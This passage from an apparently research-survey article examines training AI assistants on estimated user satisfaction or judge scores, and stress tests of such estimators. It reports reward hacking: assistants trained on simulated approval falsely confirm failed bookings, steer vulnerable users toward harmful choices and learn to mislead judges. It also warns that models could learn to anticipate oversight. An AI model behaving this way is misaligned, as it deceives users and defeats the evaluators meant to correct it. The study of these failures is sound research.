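Zhang and colleagues call the agreement term "calibration", but it measures how close each prediction is to the judge's score for that answer, which differs from agreement in level. The table shows this measure for the validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers. The middle column shows a version of RLCR that was adapted to this task and uses only SEE's first phase.

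| Model and judge | Untrained | First phase only | SEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

For Qwen with GPT-5.4, the improvement from 0.63 to 0.73 means the typical error fell from about 1.8 points to about 1.3. The methods ranked in the same order by agreement on three other benchmarks, for both models. The adapted RLCR runs used larger batches, but SEE kept its lead when Zhang and colleagues ran it with the same batch size.

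SEE used 160 different prompts, while the adapted RLCR used about 5,000. The saving in judging is smaller, because SEE produces new answers to the same prompts in every cycle. Over 15 cycles, the judge has up to 19,200 answers to score, compared with about 80,000 for the adapted RLCR. SEE reached the adapted RLCR's final scores after about a third of its own run. But the airline's staff would need almost two years to grade 19,200 conversations at 200 a week, so the method is practical only with an automatic judge.

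Agreement also improved with the two judges that took no part in training, by 0.085 for Claude and 0.058 for Gemini, compared with 0.099 for GPT-5.4. This would not have happened if the model had learned only GPT-5.4's peculiarities. But language models from different companies share many errors, so the model may have learned some errors that all three judges make. No people scored the answers, so the experiment can't show whether customers or staff would agree with the judges.

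### Was the ability already there?

The paper's title claims that models can predict a judge before being trained to do so. The main evidence is the untrained Qwen model's agreement of 0.63 and a test of the probabilities it assigns to the ten possible scores. In that test, the judge's score was among the model's five most likely scores 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Random guessing is too easy a standard, because a model that ignored the answer but knew that judges seldom give very low scores would beat 50%. The two examples that Zhang and colleagues print in full suggest that the untrained model did something similar. In one, it wrongly described a rifle, and in the other it gave poor advice about a crashing program. It predicted the same five scores both times (8, 8, 8, 2 and 2), although the judge gave each answer a 2 for helpfulness.

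The trained model gave different answers to these prompts and predicted helpfulness scores of 8 and 5, which matched the judge's scores exactly. It also agreed with the judge at both low and high scores, while the untrained model agreed most in the middle of the scale. Guessing the same score every time could not produce this pattern, so SEE probably did improve discrimination. A rank correlation between the predicted scores and the judge's scores would show by how much.

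*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) proposes a more modest and plausible version of the claim, that pretrained models already contain a weak signal of confidence and training mainly helps them express it. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model expressed almost none of this signal, since its stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 54% of the time, barely above chance. SEE's 160 prompts are weak evidence that little learning took place, because the second phase could use up to 6,000 corrected answers over the whole run.

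### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen without some of SEE's parts. The table shows the results on HelpSteer2 and on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users.

| | HelpSteer2 quality | HelpSteer2 agreement | WildBench quality | WildBench agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| Full SEE | 0.704 | 0.731 | 0.567 | 0.609 |
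| No reinforcement learning | 0.642 | 0.696 | 0.464 | 0.601 |
| Second phase trains the whole response | 0.652 | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.579 |
| Random selection of answers | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.562 | 0.589 |

The second phase alone, without reinforcement learning, produced almost all of the gain in agreement on WildBench and about two thirds of it on HelpSteer2. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from direct correction with the judge's scores.

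Training only the score tokens seems to affect the answers too. In the same row, quality on WildBench fell to 0.464, from 0.560 for the untrained model, and it fell by a similar amount on the other two open-ended benchmarks. One likely reason is that the same weights produce both the scores and the answers, so correcting one can change the other. The averages include only responses with readable predictions, so a change in which responses counted may explain part of the drop. In the full method, reinforcement learning made up for the loss.

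Small differences in the table mean little, because each figure comes from a single training run. Changing SEE's batch size alone moved agreement by up to 0.022, about as much as random selection did. The first phase also rewards agreement, so this measure may overstate how well the method works. A measure that training did not target, such as the rank correlation, would be a stricter test.

### Choosing replies and passing on customers

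Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model could use its predictions to pick the best of its own drafts or to pass difficult prompts to a stronger model, but they tested neither. SEE's agreement figures are a poor guide to how well either use would work, because they don't measure whether the predictions correctly rank replies to the same prompt or whether they are too high or too low overall for a fixed threshold.

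Damani and colleagues tested a use of this kind on questions with known answers. They sampled several answers to each question and weighted each answer's vote by the model's confidence in it. Averaged over seven datasets, this was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or choosing the most confident answer. The result is encouraging for SEE, but open-ended replies are harder to combine because two good ones may have nothing in common.

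### What re-fitting can and cannot correct

Repeatedly correcting an estimate against a judge's scores keeps it from drifting away from them. Suppose that early in training, the airline's judge gives confident replies an average of 7, and the assistant learns to predict 7 for them. Training then makes all its replies sound confident, including the poor ones, and the judge's average falls to 5. The old prediction is now 2 points too high. Training on newly judged replies lowers it to 5, provided those replies come from the current assistant, as the statistical corrections also require.

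SEE approximately meets this condition, because the answers in each second phase come from the ten training steps just before it. Ma and colleagues provide some evidence that the condition matters. When they trained the confidence on answers that did not come from the current model, the average calibration error rose from 0.128 to 0.223, and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. SEE's ablations don't show how much repetition helps, because none of them compares 15 rounds of correction with a single round at the start or the end.

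Re-fitting cannot remove the judge's own errors. The estimate's total error has two parts:

estimate − staff's score = (estimate − judge's score) + (judge's score − staff's score).

More judged replies reduce only the first part of the error, the gap between the assistant's prediction and the judge's score. If the judge gives 7 to a false booking confirmation that the staff would score 3, re-fitting teaches the assistant to predict 7. The assistant then matches the judge exactly, but its prediction is still 4 points too high.

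*QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, describes a judge with an error of this kind. When the judge had no reference report for comparison, it gave about half of the responses a score close to the maximum of 1. A model re-fitted to those scores would learn to predict near-perfect scores for about half its reports, and its predictions would closely match the judge's scores despite the judge's error. Adding a second judge may not resolve the problem, because the two judges can disagree. When a different model ranked three responses to each of 45 tasks, it gave the same order as the original judge on 28 of them.

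The airline can estimate the second part of the error only by having staff grade some of the replies. It has to keep doing this because training against a flawed judge can make that part grow. Zhang and colleagues add that a model trained to anticipate an evaluator could also learn to anticipate automated oversight, and they recommend independent oversight in sensitive uses.

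## Training experiments: estimated interaction quality as the reward

SEE kept a separate judge in the reward throughout training. Other researchers have used an estimate of the user's satisfaction as the reward itself. If the estimate is good enough, the airline could train its assistant without having anyone grade the training conversations. Training on an estimate nearly always raises it, so the useful test is whether other measures improve too.

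### Ratings from a bus timetable line

"Interaction Quality" got its technical meaning from research on telephone systems. Three experts annotated 200 recorded calls to Let's Go, a bus information service. At each of the 4,885 turns, they rated the call so far from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied), and the median of the three ratings became the label. The researchers chose experts because callers' own ratings vary widely. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues trained an estimator on these labels and used its estimates as the reward for training systems that help people find restaurants, hotels and laptops (*Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, 2017).

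The estimator is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that predicts the rating from 16 measurements of how the call is going, such as the speech recogniser's confidence, the number of times it failed to understand the caller, and whether the system has just repeated a question. None of them measures what the caller wants or whether the answer is right. An estimator trained on calls about buses can therefore score calls about hotels, but a wrong answer lowers the score only if it disrupts the call.

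### One call, two rewards

Earlier systems learned from task success, with a small penalty for each turn. Ultes and colleagues kept the penalty and replaced success with estimated quality. If T is the number of turns and q is the estimated quality at the end of the call, the two rewards are

task-success reward = −T + 20 if the call succeeds, and −T if it fails

quality reward = −T + 5 × (q − 1).

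Suppose a call takes eight turns and finds the right restaurant, but the estimator gives it a 1. The task-success reward is −8 + 20 = 12, and the quality reward is −8 + 0 = −8. Ultes and colleagues include an example of a successful call rated 1. The caller asked for expensive European food at the start, but the system repeated its welcome message and then asked about the price range three times before it suggested a café.

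The two rewards can also rank calls in opposite orders. Suppose another call runs smoothly for five turns but ends with the wrong restaurant, and the estimator gives it a 4. This call earns −5 under the task-success reward and −5 + 15 = 10 under the quality reward. The quality reward favours this failed call by 18 points, while task success favours the other call by 17. Which order is right depends on what the operator wants. Ultes and colleagues argue for satisfaction because users decide whether to keep using the system. They also point out that a deployed system usually doesn't know the caller's goal, so it can't compute task success.

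### How accurate the estimator was

The main measure of the estimator's accuracy is average recall, which is the share of turns with a given rating that the estimator labels correctly, averaged over the five ratings. Random guessing would score 0.20. The estimator's published score was 0.55, compared with 0.69 for people on the same task. Its accuracy was 0.89 if a neighbouring rating also counts as correct.

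Both of the estimator's figures were too high because the usual test allowed parts of one call to appear in both the training set and the test set. Each label describes a call from its beginning up to one turn, so the labels for two successive turns cover nearly the same conversation. Ultes (2019), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, introduced a neural network that reads the turns in sequence, and tested the estimators both in the usual way and with each call kept entirely in one set.

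| Estimator | Average recall, overlapping calls | Average recall, separate calls | Neighbours count, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM used in 2017 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Earlier neural network | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| New network | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| New network that also weights turns by importance | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Memorising parts of the test calls made the new network appear to outperform people when the training and test calls overlapped. When they were separate, it did about as well as the 2017 estimator had appeared to. Ultes chose the version in the last row as the new reward.

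One rating point of quality is worth 5 points of reward, as much as five turns or a quarter of a successful task, and the calls in these experiments lasted between four and ten turns on average. Ultes considers an error of one rating point unimportant for the reward, but a system that learned to gain the extra rating point without improving the call would still receive the 5 points.

### Policies trained on estimated quality

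Ultes and colleagues compared the two rewards in simulation. A program with a fixed goal played the caller, and an error model distorted what the system understood at rates of 0%, 15% or 30%. For each task type and error rate, they trained policies on 1,000 calls and tested them on 100 more, with three repetitions.

Without noise, success rates under the two rewards differed by at most four percentage points in the five main domains. In a sixth domain, labelled TV, the success rate was 92% after training on task success and 86% after training on quality.

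Training on quality gave higher estimated quality than training on success in all 18 combinations of domain and noise. The success rate was lower in 13 of them and higher in three. Four of the decreases and none of the increases were statistically significant. In the clearest case, Cambridge hotels with 15% noise, quality rose from 2.69 to 3.21 while success fell from 79% to 66%. By the task-success formula, the policy trained on success earned an average of 8.5 points and the one trained on quality earned 6.7. By the quality formula, they earned 1.2 and 4.5.

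Ultes and colleagues suggest that noise narrows the difference in satisfaction between successful and failed calls, because even a successful call is unpleasant if the system keeps misunderstanding the caller. The quality reward then favors success less strongly. It may also discourage useful questions. When the system mishears, asking again can be the best way to get the right answer, but repeated questions are among the estimator's 16 measurements. The hotel calls shortened from 7.3 turns to 6.5, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

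The 2019 simulations only partly repeated the pattern. The table shows cases from both studies where success was significantly lower after training on estimated interaction quality.

| Study, domain and noise | Estimator | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Quality, trained on success | Quality, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Cambridge hotels, 15% | SVM | 0.79 | 0.66 | 2.69 | 3.21 |
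| 2017, Cambridge restaurants, 30% | SVM | 0.84 | 0.76 | 3.34 | 3.46 |
| 2019, Cambridge hotels, 15% | SVM | 0.96 | 0.89 | 2.90 | 2.88 |
| 2019, San Francisco restaurants, 15% | New network | 0.90 | 0.84 | 2.85 | 3.01 |
| 2019, San Francisco hotels, 30% | SVM | 0.83 | 0.76 | 2.50 | 2.63 |

Only the first and fourth rows also have a significant rise in quality. In the 2019 run for Cambridge hotels, success fell again but quality didn't rise, so the policy had learned less well. In San Francisco restaurants with 30% noise, both success and quality were higher after training on quality. Averaged over all five domains, training on quality lowered success by at most three points at any noise level. The two rewards therefore conflicted in some cases, but the conflict was usually small in these simple tasks.

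### Who measured the quality

The improvements in quality are weak evidence that the calls got better, because Ultes and colleagues computed average quality with the same estimator that supplied the reward. No expert rated the new calls. A policy that exploited a flaw in the estimator would get the same high average as one that made calls more pleasant.

Ultes could have used the two estimators in the 2019 study to check each other, but reports the quality of each quality-trained policy only from the estimator used to train it. For the policies trained on task success, Ultes reports scores from both. With 30% noise, their average quality over all domains was 2.49 according to the SVM and 2.78 according to the new network. This difference of 0.29 is about as large as the gain from training on the SVM's scores (0.31) and larger than the gain from training on the network's scores (0.19).

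Ultes and colleagues obtained a separate measure from real callers, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk to telephone the Cambridge restaurant system. After each call, the callers reported whether they had found what they were looking for and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 6. The researchers trained two policies on each of three rewards: task success, estimated quality and the callers' satisfaction ratings. For task success, they used only the calls in which the caller's report matched the objective result.

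All three rewards led to similar success rates. Callers were slightly more satisfied with policies trained on estimated quality than with those trained on task success, and slightly more satisfied still with those trained on callers' own ratings. This is better evidence than the simulations, because the callers had no part in building the estimator. But the differences are small and come from learning curves for two policies per reward. The trial also used an easy domain, where rewarding estimated quality and rewarding task success had led to equal success rates in noise-free simulation.

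### Training on feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what an assistant learns when it trains on the approval of simulated users. A language model played these users, who had goals and opinions about the assistant. The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers.

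After each reply, another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the reply from 1 to 10. The program calculates the reward as the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, so a probability of 60% for an 8 and 40% for a 3 gives a reward of 6. It then averages these rewards over the turns of the conversation. The top sixteenth of conversations serve as "thumbs up" examples and the bottom sixteenth as "thumbs down" examples for the next round of training.

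In most runs, this selection draws one conversation per opening message, so it compares different users. Unlike GRPO, it doesn't cancel out the effect of a generous user.

One of the four test settings closely resembles the airline case. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant claimed that the booking had succeeded, discouraged the user from booking at all, or carried on as if nothing had happened. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use or theft when the user wanted approval, to leave out the dangers of a harmful choice, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar ones.

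The rating was a reasonable estimate of the simulated user's satisfaction, since the false confirmation did please the user, but a poor estimate of whether the assistant had helped. Satisfaction was similarly unrelated to task success in GAUGE. A more realistic simulated user would give the same rating if real users can't see the error either.

### A small group of vulnerable users

Because most real users might reject harmful advice, Williams and colleagues mixed users who reward it with users who don't, in a setting where people discuss personal problems with a chatbot. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background notes about their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating the other 98% properly.

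The assistant learned to identify vulnerable users even when the notes did not describe a weakness. In one run, half the users were vulnerable and only their favourite colour set them apart, so the assistant used the colour to identify them. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, it had to work out the type of user from the conversation. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and in 20% of the others.

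Selecting extreme scores may help explain how so few users had such an effect. If the positive examples are the top-scoring sixteenth (6.25%) of conversations across all users, conversations with the vulnerable 2% can make up almost a third of them.

An audit of a random sample would probably miss behaviour like this. Among the airline's 200 graded conversations, about four would involve such users. If all four turned from good to bad, the share of good conversations would fall by two percentage points, less than the standard error of 3.4 points. The staff could still notice these conversations if they looked at the worst ones rather than the average.

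Standard tests also missed the harmful behavior. Training hardly changed the models' scores on most of the benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity that Williams and colleagues used. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ from the untrained model's. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

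### Filtering with an outside judge

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini inspect the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict limit. A fourth version used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

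In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings. But the user's rating still rewarded any way of avoiding bad news, so the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which the judge often failed to flag as a problem. In the setting about personal problems, the judge detected most of the harm, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained after filtering.

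These experiments show that training on user approval can produce such behaviour, but not how often it would. No real users took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The booking tool consistently failed, and in one setting a harmful choice always led to a pleasant experience that raised later ratings. (OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025 is a case with real users.)

### The same simulator for training and testing

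Several later experiments use a simulated user's emotions as the reward. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a person seeking support and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100 after each reply. The reward was the final score divided by 100. Training on 500 scenarios raised the small model Qwen2.5-7B's score on a benchmark of supportive conversations from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

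DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing by default, so the result mainly shows that Qwen learned to raise DeepSeek-V3's score. But the gain carried over to everyday chat, where the score rose from 37.8 to 62.1. The trained model scored 59.6 instead of 79.2 with a more reserved version of the simulated user. Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in emotion by fixed reasoning steps. Those steps can make the score repeatable without necessarily making it an accurate measure of how people would feel.

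*EIBench* (2026) likewise uses the final state of its simulated user as both a training reward and its only evaluation measure. It also rewards each reply that leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) gives a reward of +1, 0 or −1 depending on the user's next emotion and normalises these rewards across several replies to the same message, as GRPO does.

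### A simulated user's private rating

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) compares a simulated user's own rating with a separate judge's rating. After each assistant reply, the simulator writes an evaluation and then the user's next message. The evaluation contains a first-person thought, a verdict on whether the assistant followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, the type of reaction, and a short summary of any criticism or praise.

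The paper calls this evaluation a latent state, but it is ordinary generated text, separate from the user's message. The training program reads the number written at each turn and averages these numbers over the conversation. This is simpler than the weighted average Williams and colleagues used in their experiments. If a simulator gives 4 and 5 equal probability, the weighted average is always 4.5, while the written rating is 4 or 5 by chance. Whole numbers also produce more ties, which leave GRPO with less to learn from.

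The training data came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. WildChat doesn't include users' ratings, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them. For each turn, Gemini read the conversation, including the user's next message, and wrote down what the user probably thought. This produced 238,636 evaluations. The next message is good evidence when the user complains or says thank you, but Gemini classified 85% of the reactions as neutral. In those cases, the rating must depend largely on Gemini's own assessment of the reply.

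Gemini also had instructions to consider only what a user could notice, such as a missing item or the wrong format. This makes the simulated user more realistic, but it also means that a convincing false booking confirmation should get a high rating. The booking assistant learned to exploit this weakness.

Naous and colleagues compared the simulators' ratings with people's ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics or document writing. The rank correlation was 0.38 for their simulator with 4 billion parameters and 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only instructed to act as a user. With 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, not a significant difference. Larger trained simulators matched Gemini's inferred ratings more closely (0.45 for the largest, 0.39 for the smallest), but their overall agreement with people hardly changed with size. The larger models may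 therefore have partly learned Gemini's judgment rather than the users'.

The written thoughts did not make the ratings more accurate. Ratings from a 12-billion-parameter simulator that wrote only a rating had a correlation of 0.45 with Gemini's, compared with 0.43 for a simulator that wrote the full evaluation. The simulator that wrote the full evaluation did produce more realistic user messages.

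### The simulated user against a separate judge

Naous and colleagues compared two rewards by training a very small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO. A simulator with 4 billion parameters played the user for up to three turns, and the algorithm compared eight conversations that began with the same message. The reward was either the simulator's own rating or a rating from Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model that read the conversation but did not take part in it. This larger model is another estimator in this experiment because its scores are used as a reward, although the paper calls it an external judge.

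The final test used 1,024 tasks from WildBench, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements. "Satisfaction" in the results is the share of requirements that the assistant's answers met, so it is closer to task success than to a user's feelings. Compute is the estimated number of arithmetic operations in the reinforcement learning run, in units of 10¹⁹.

| Simulated user | Source of reward | Compute | Requirements satisfied |
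|---|---|---|---|
| (Untrained assistant) | | | 28.8% |
| Instructions only | Separate judge | 5.26 | 39.8% |
| Instructions only | Simulator's rating | 2.10 | 40.5% |
| Trained on user messages only | Separate judge | 5.29 | 40.6% |
| Trained with evaluations | Separate judge | 5.48 | 41.1% |
| Trained with evaluations | Simulator's rating | 2.45 | 41.4% |

Every arrangement raised the score by 11 to 13 points, so all of these estimates were good enough to train on for the length of these runs. For the simulator trained with evaluations, the assistant scored 41.44% when the reward was the simulator's own rating and 41.08% when it was the separate judge's. That difference is too small to be meaningful. Each figure averages three rounds of sampling answers from one trained assistant, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.97. From sampling alone, the true difference could be about two points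 in either direction, and repeating the training would add more variation. The simulator's rating may be as good a reward as the judge's, but the experiment can't show that it is better.

The difference in compute is much clearer. Using the simulator's own rating cut compute by 55%, because the program no longer had to run the larger judge after every turn. The figures don't include the one-time work of having Gemini write 238,636 evaluations and then training the simulator. A simulator that is only given instructions needs neither step, and using its own rating still led to a score of 40.5%.

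Part of the saving in compute comes from comparing a small simulator with a large judge. Naous and colleagues justify the judge's size with a test in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the reward, and the assistant reached only 32.5% with the instructed simulator and 34.8% with the trained one. But the instructed simulator, Gemma3-4B, is not much larger than that Qwen model, and its ratings worked about as well as those of the 14-billion-parameter judge. A separate judge built on Gemma3-4B might also have worked, using much less compute than the larger one, but the paper doesn't test this.

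### Gemini as teacher and examiner

Gemini 3.1 Pro decided which checklist requirements the final answers satisfied. Its scores did not enter the reward directly, so this check is more independent than those in the telephone experiments and in *RLVER*, where the source of the reward also did the scoring. Gemini also had specific points to check instead of having to give a general impression.

Gemini judged the final test, but it had also written the evaluations used to train the simulator to rate. If Gemini overvalues a certain style, the simulator can learn to reward that style, the assistant can learn to produce it, and Gemini can then overvalue it again. This bias could favour the simulator trained with evaluations over the other arrangements. It can't explain most of the improvement, because assistants trained with the instructed simulator and its own ratings, which did not come from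 Gemini's evaluations, scored within a point of the best result.

A panel of people, or a judge from another company that played no part in creating the training data, could measure how much of that last point is real. For the airline, checking that the bookings are correct would be more important, because the simulated user has no access to the booking system and the checklist is based on the written answer.

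## Stress experiments: optimising an estimate while a reference is held back

In a stress experiment, researchers optimise a model against an estimator, hard enough for the estimator's errors to matter, and regularly score the answers with a reference kept out of the loop. As long as both scores rise together, the estimator is still usable. If the estimator's score keeps climbing while the reference's score stalls or falls, the model is gaining from the estimator's errors. Agreement studies, by contrast, measure an estimator on answers that nobody has optimised against it. Training experiments do optimise, but in several of them the model that supplied the reward also measured the result.

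A remedy can look good in such an experiment just because it slows training. Yang and colleagues therefore also track the reward on the training tasks, which shows whether the model is still learning.

### A reward model in place of people

The design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring overoptimisation with human raters would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. Although the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, its scores were never used to train the language model.

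They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed one of two curves:

best-of-n selection: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

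Gao and colleagues fitted the constants α and β to the data. Both curves rise from zero, peak and fall. The peak is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at 2.7 times for reinforcement learning.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so we can translate the curve into numbers of drafts. Here it is with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

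| Drafts (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also covers much more distance than best-of-n for the same gain, so d is not a common scale for the two.

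One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 drafts and a small proxy, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. With 1,000 drafts it returned an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. With 30,000 drafts it returned an answer about a pothole. The gold model scored that 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the fixed reference can be wrong too.

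### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Random noise in the proxy explains why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, just as luck inflates the score of the best of the airline's ten versions. If noise and quality are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, each extra point of proxy score comes with half a point of gold score on average.

Noise of this kind slows improvement but never reverses it, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, though they infer this from the shape of the curves and did not test it directly. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

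Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell more slowly. More labelled pairs also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. The size of the language model made little difference. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion.

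Gao and colleagues also projected the effect of periodically retraining the proxy on fresh labels, which resembles SEE's repeated correction. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, splitting a run of length d into k rounds adds β × d × ln k to the gold score. At the distance where a single proxy would peak under reinforcement learning, three rounds would roughly double the gain. They expect this projection to fail once the rounds become very short.

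### How far a given number of comparisons will go

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more labelled pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The formula comes from a selection problem in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the average, and selecting it takes a KL divergence K of about ln N. The gain therefore can't grow faster than √K. The number of comparisons is another limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest.

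By this formula, the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. Stopping earlier wastes some of the data, and going further adds no gain and risks a fall. Extra labels help only a little. If the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln M), squaring the number of comparisons raises it by only 41%. The airline can't calculate a stopping point from this formula, though, because the full version also depends on how many of the compared answers are relevant to a new customer's question.

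The theory predicts a plateau. If the proxy always gave the expected gold score given the comparisons, optimising it harder would never lower the gold score. Trained proxies fall short of this ideal, so the gold score can decline, as Gao and colleagues observed.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Peak gain therefore clearly grows logarithmically, but the square root makes little difference to the fit. With noisy labels, ln M fitted this proxy slightly better. √(ln M) fitted the two larger proxies better. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied prompts.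 It also only selected and reweighted answers that had already been sampled, with no policy training and no human preferences.

### Language-model judges under pressure

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design on open-ended requests, with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its scores, then used the smaller judges' scores as the reward in GRPO. Most models eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge. When that judge scored answers without reasoning first, every run ended with a severe decline in the gold judge's score. With larger training judges, of up to 14 billion parameters, the gold judge's score peaked higher and fell later. Agreement with the gold judge before training gave little indication of this decline, since the largest judge's agreement was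 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

When the training judge had learned to reason from the gold judge's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising, but only because the trained model had learned to mislead both judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of each new gain was false. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three members of their held-out panel. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

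They also found a warning sign that needs no panel. It is the difference in how likely the model is to produce the same answers with and without the grading criteria in its prompt. As training succeeds, the model should answer as if it had seen the criteria, so the difference should shrink. In all four main runs, this measure reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. An airline could use this measure to decide when to send a batch of conversations to its staff.

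### Self-play with a hidden answer key

Unlike a reference model, an answer key can't share the estimator's mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used an answer key to audit self-play, in which a single model writes answers, judges them and trains on its own verdicts. The main model was Qwen3-4B, and the questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

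In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged every answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. After each round, a program compared the model's final answers on separate test questions with the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward.

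Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by switching off the model's extended reasoning and requiring short, structured answers. Before training, the model got about 21% of the full test set of 1,319 questions right but accepted 72% of its own answers.

After two rounds, the acceptance rate was 94% and accuracy was still about 20%, averaged over three runs. The gap between the estimate and the reference had grown from 0.51 to 0.74. In five-round runs, checked on 128 test questions, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

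A rising acceptance rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient, since training changed the judge along with the answers. Zhou ruled this out as the full explanation by scoring the later answers with the original, untrained judge. On the 128 questions, that judge's false-positive rate was 0.65 for answers from before training and 0.89 for answers from after it, so training had made the wrong answers more convincing. The new wrong answers were shorter on average and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic.

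### The gap and its ceiling

The size of the gap follows from the judge's two error rates and the model's accuracy. If a is the share of answers that are right, the judge accepts a × TPR of all answers correctly and (1 − a) × FPR wrongly. Subtracting the share that are right gives

gap = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR − a

= (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

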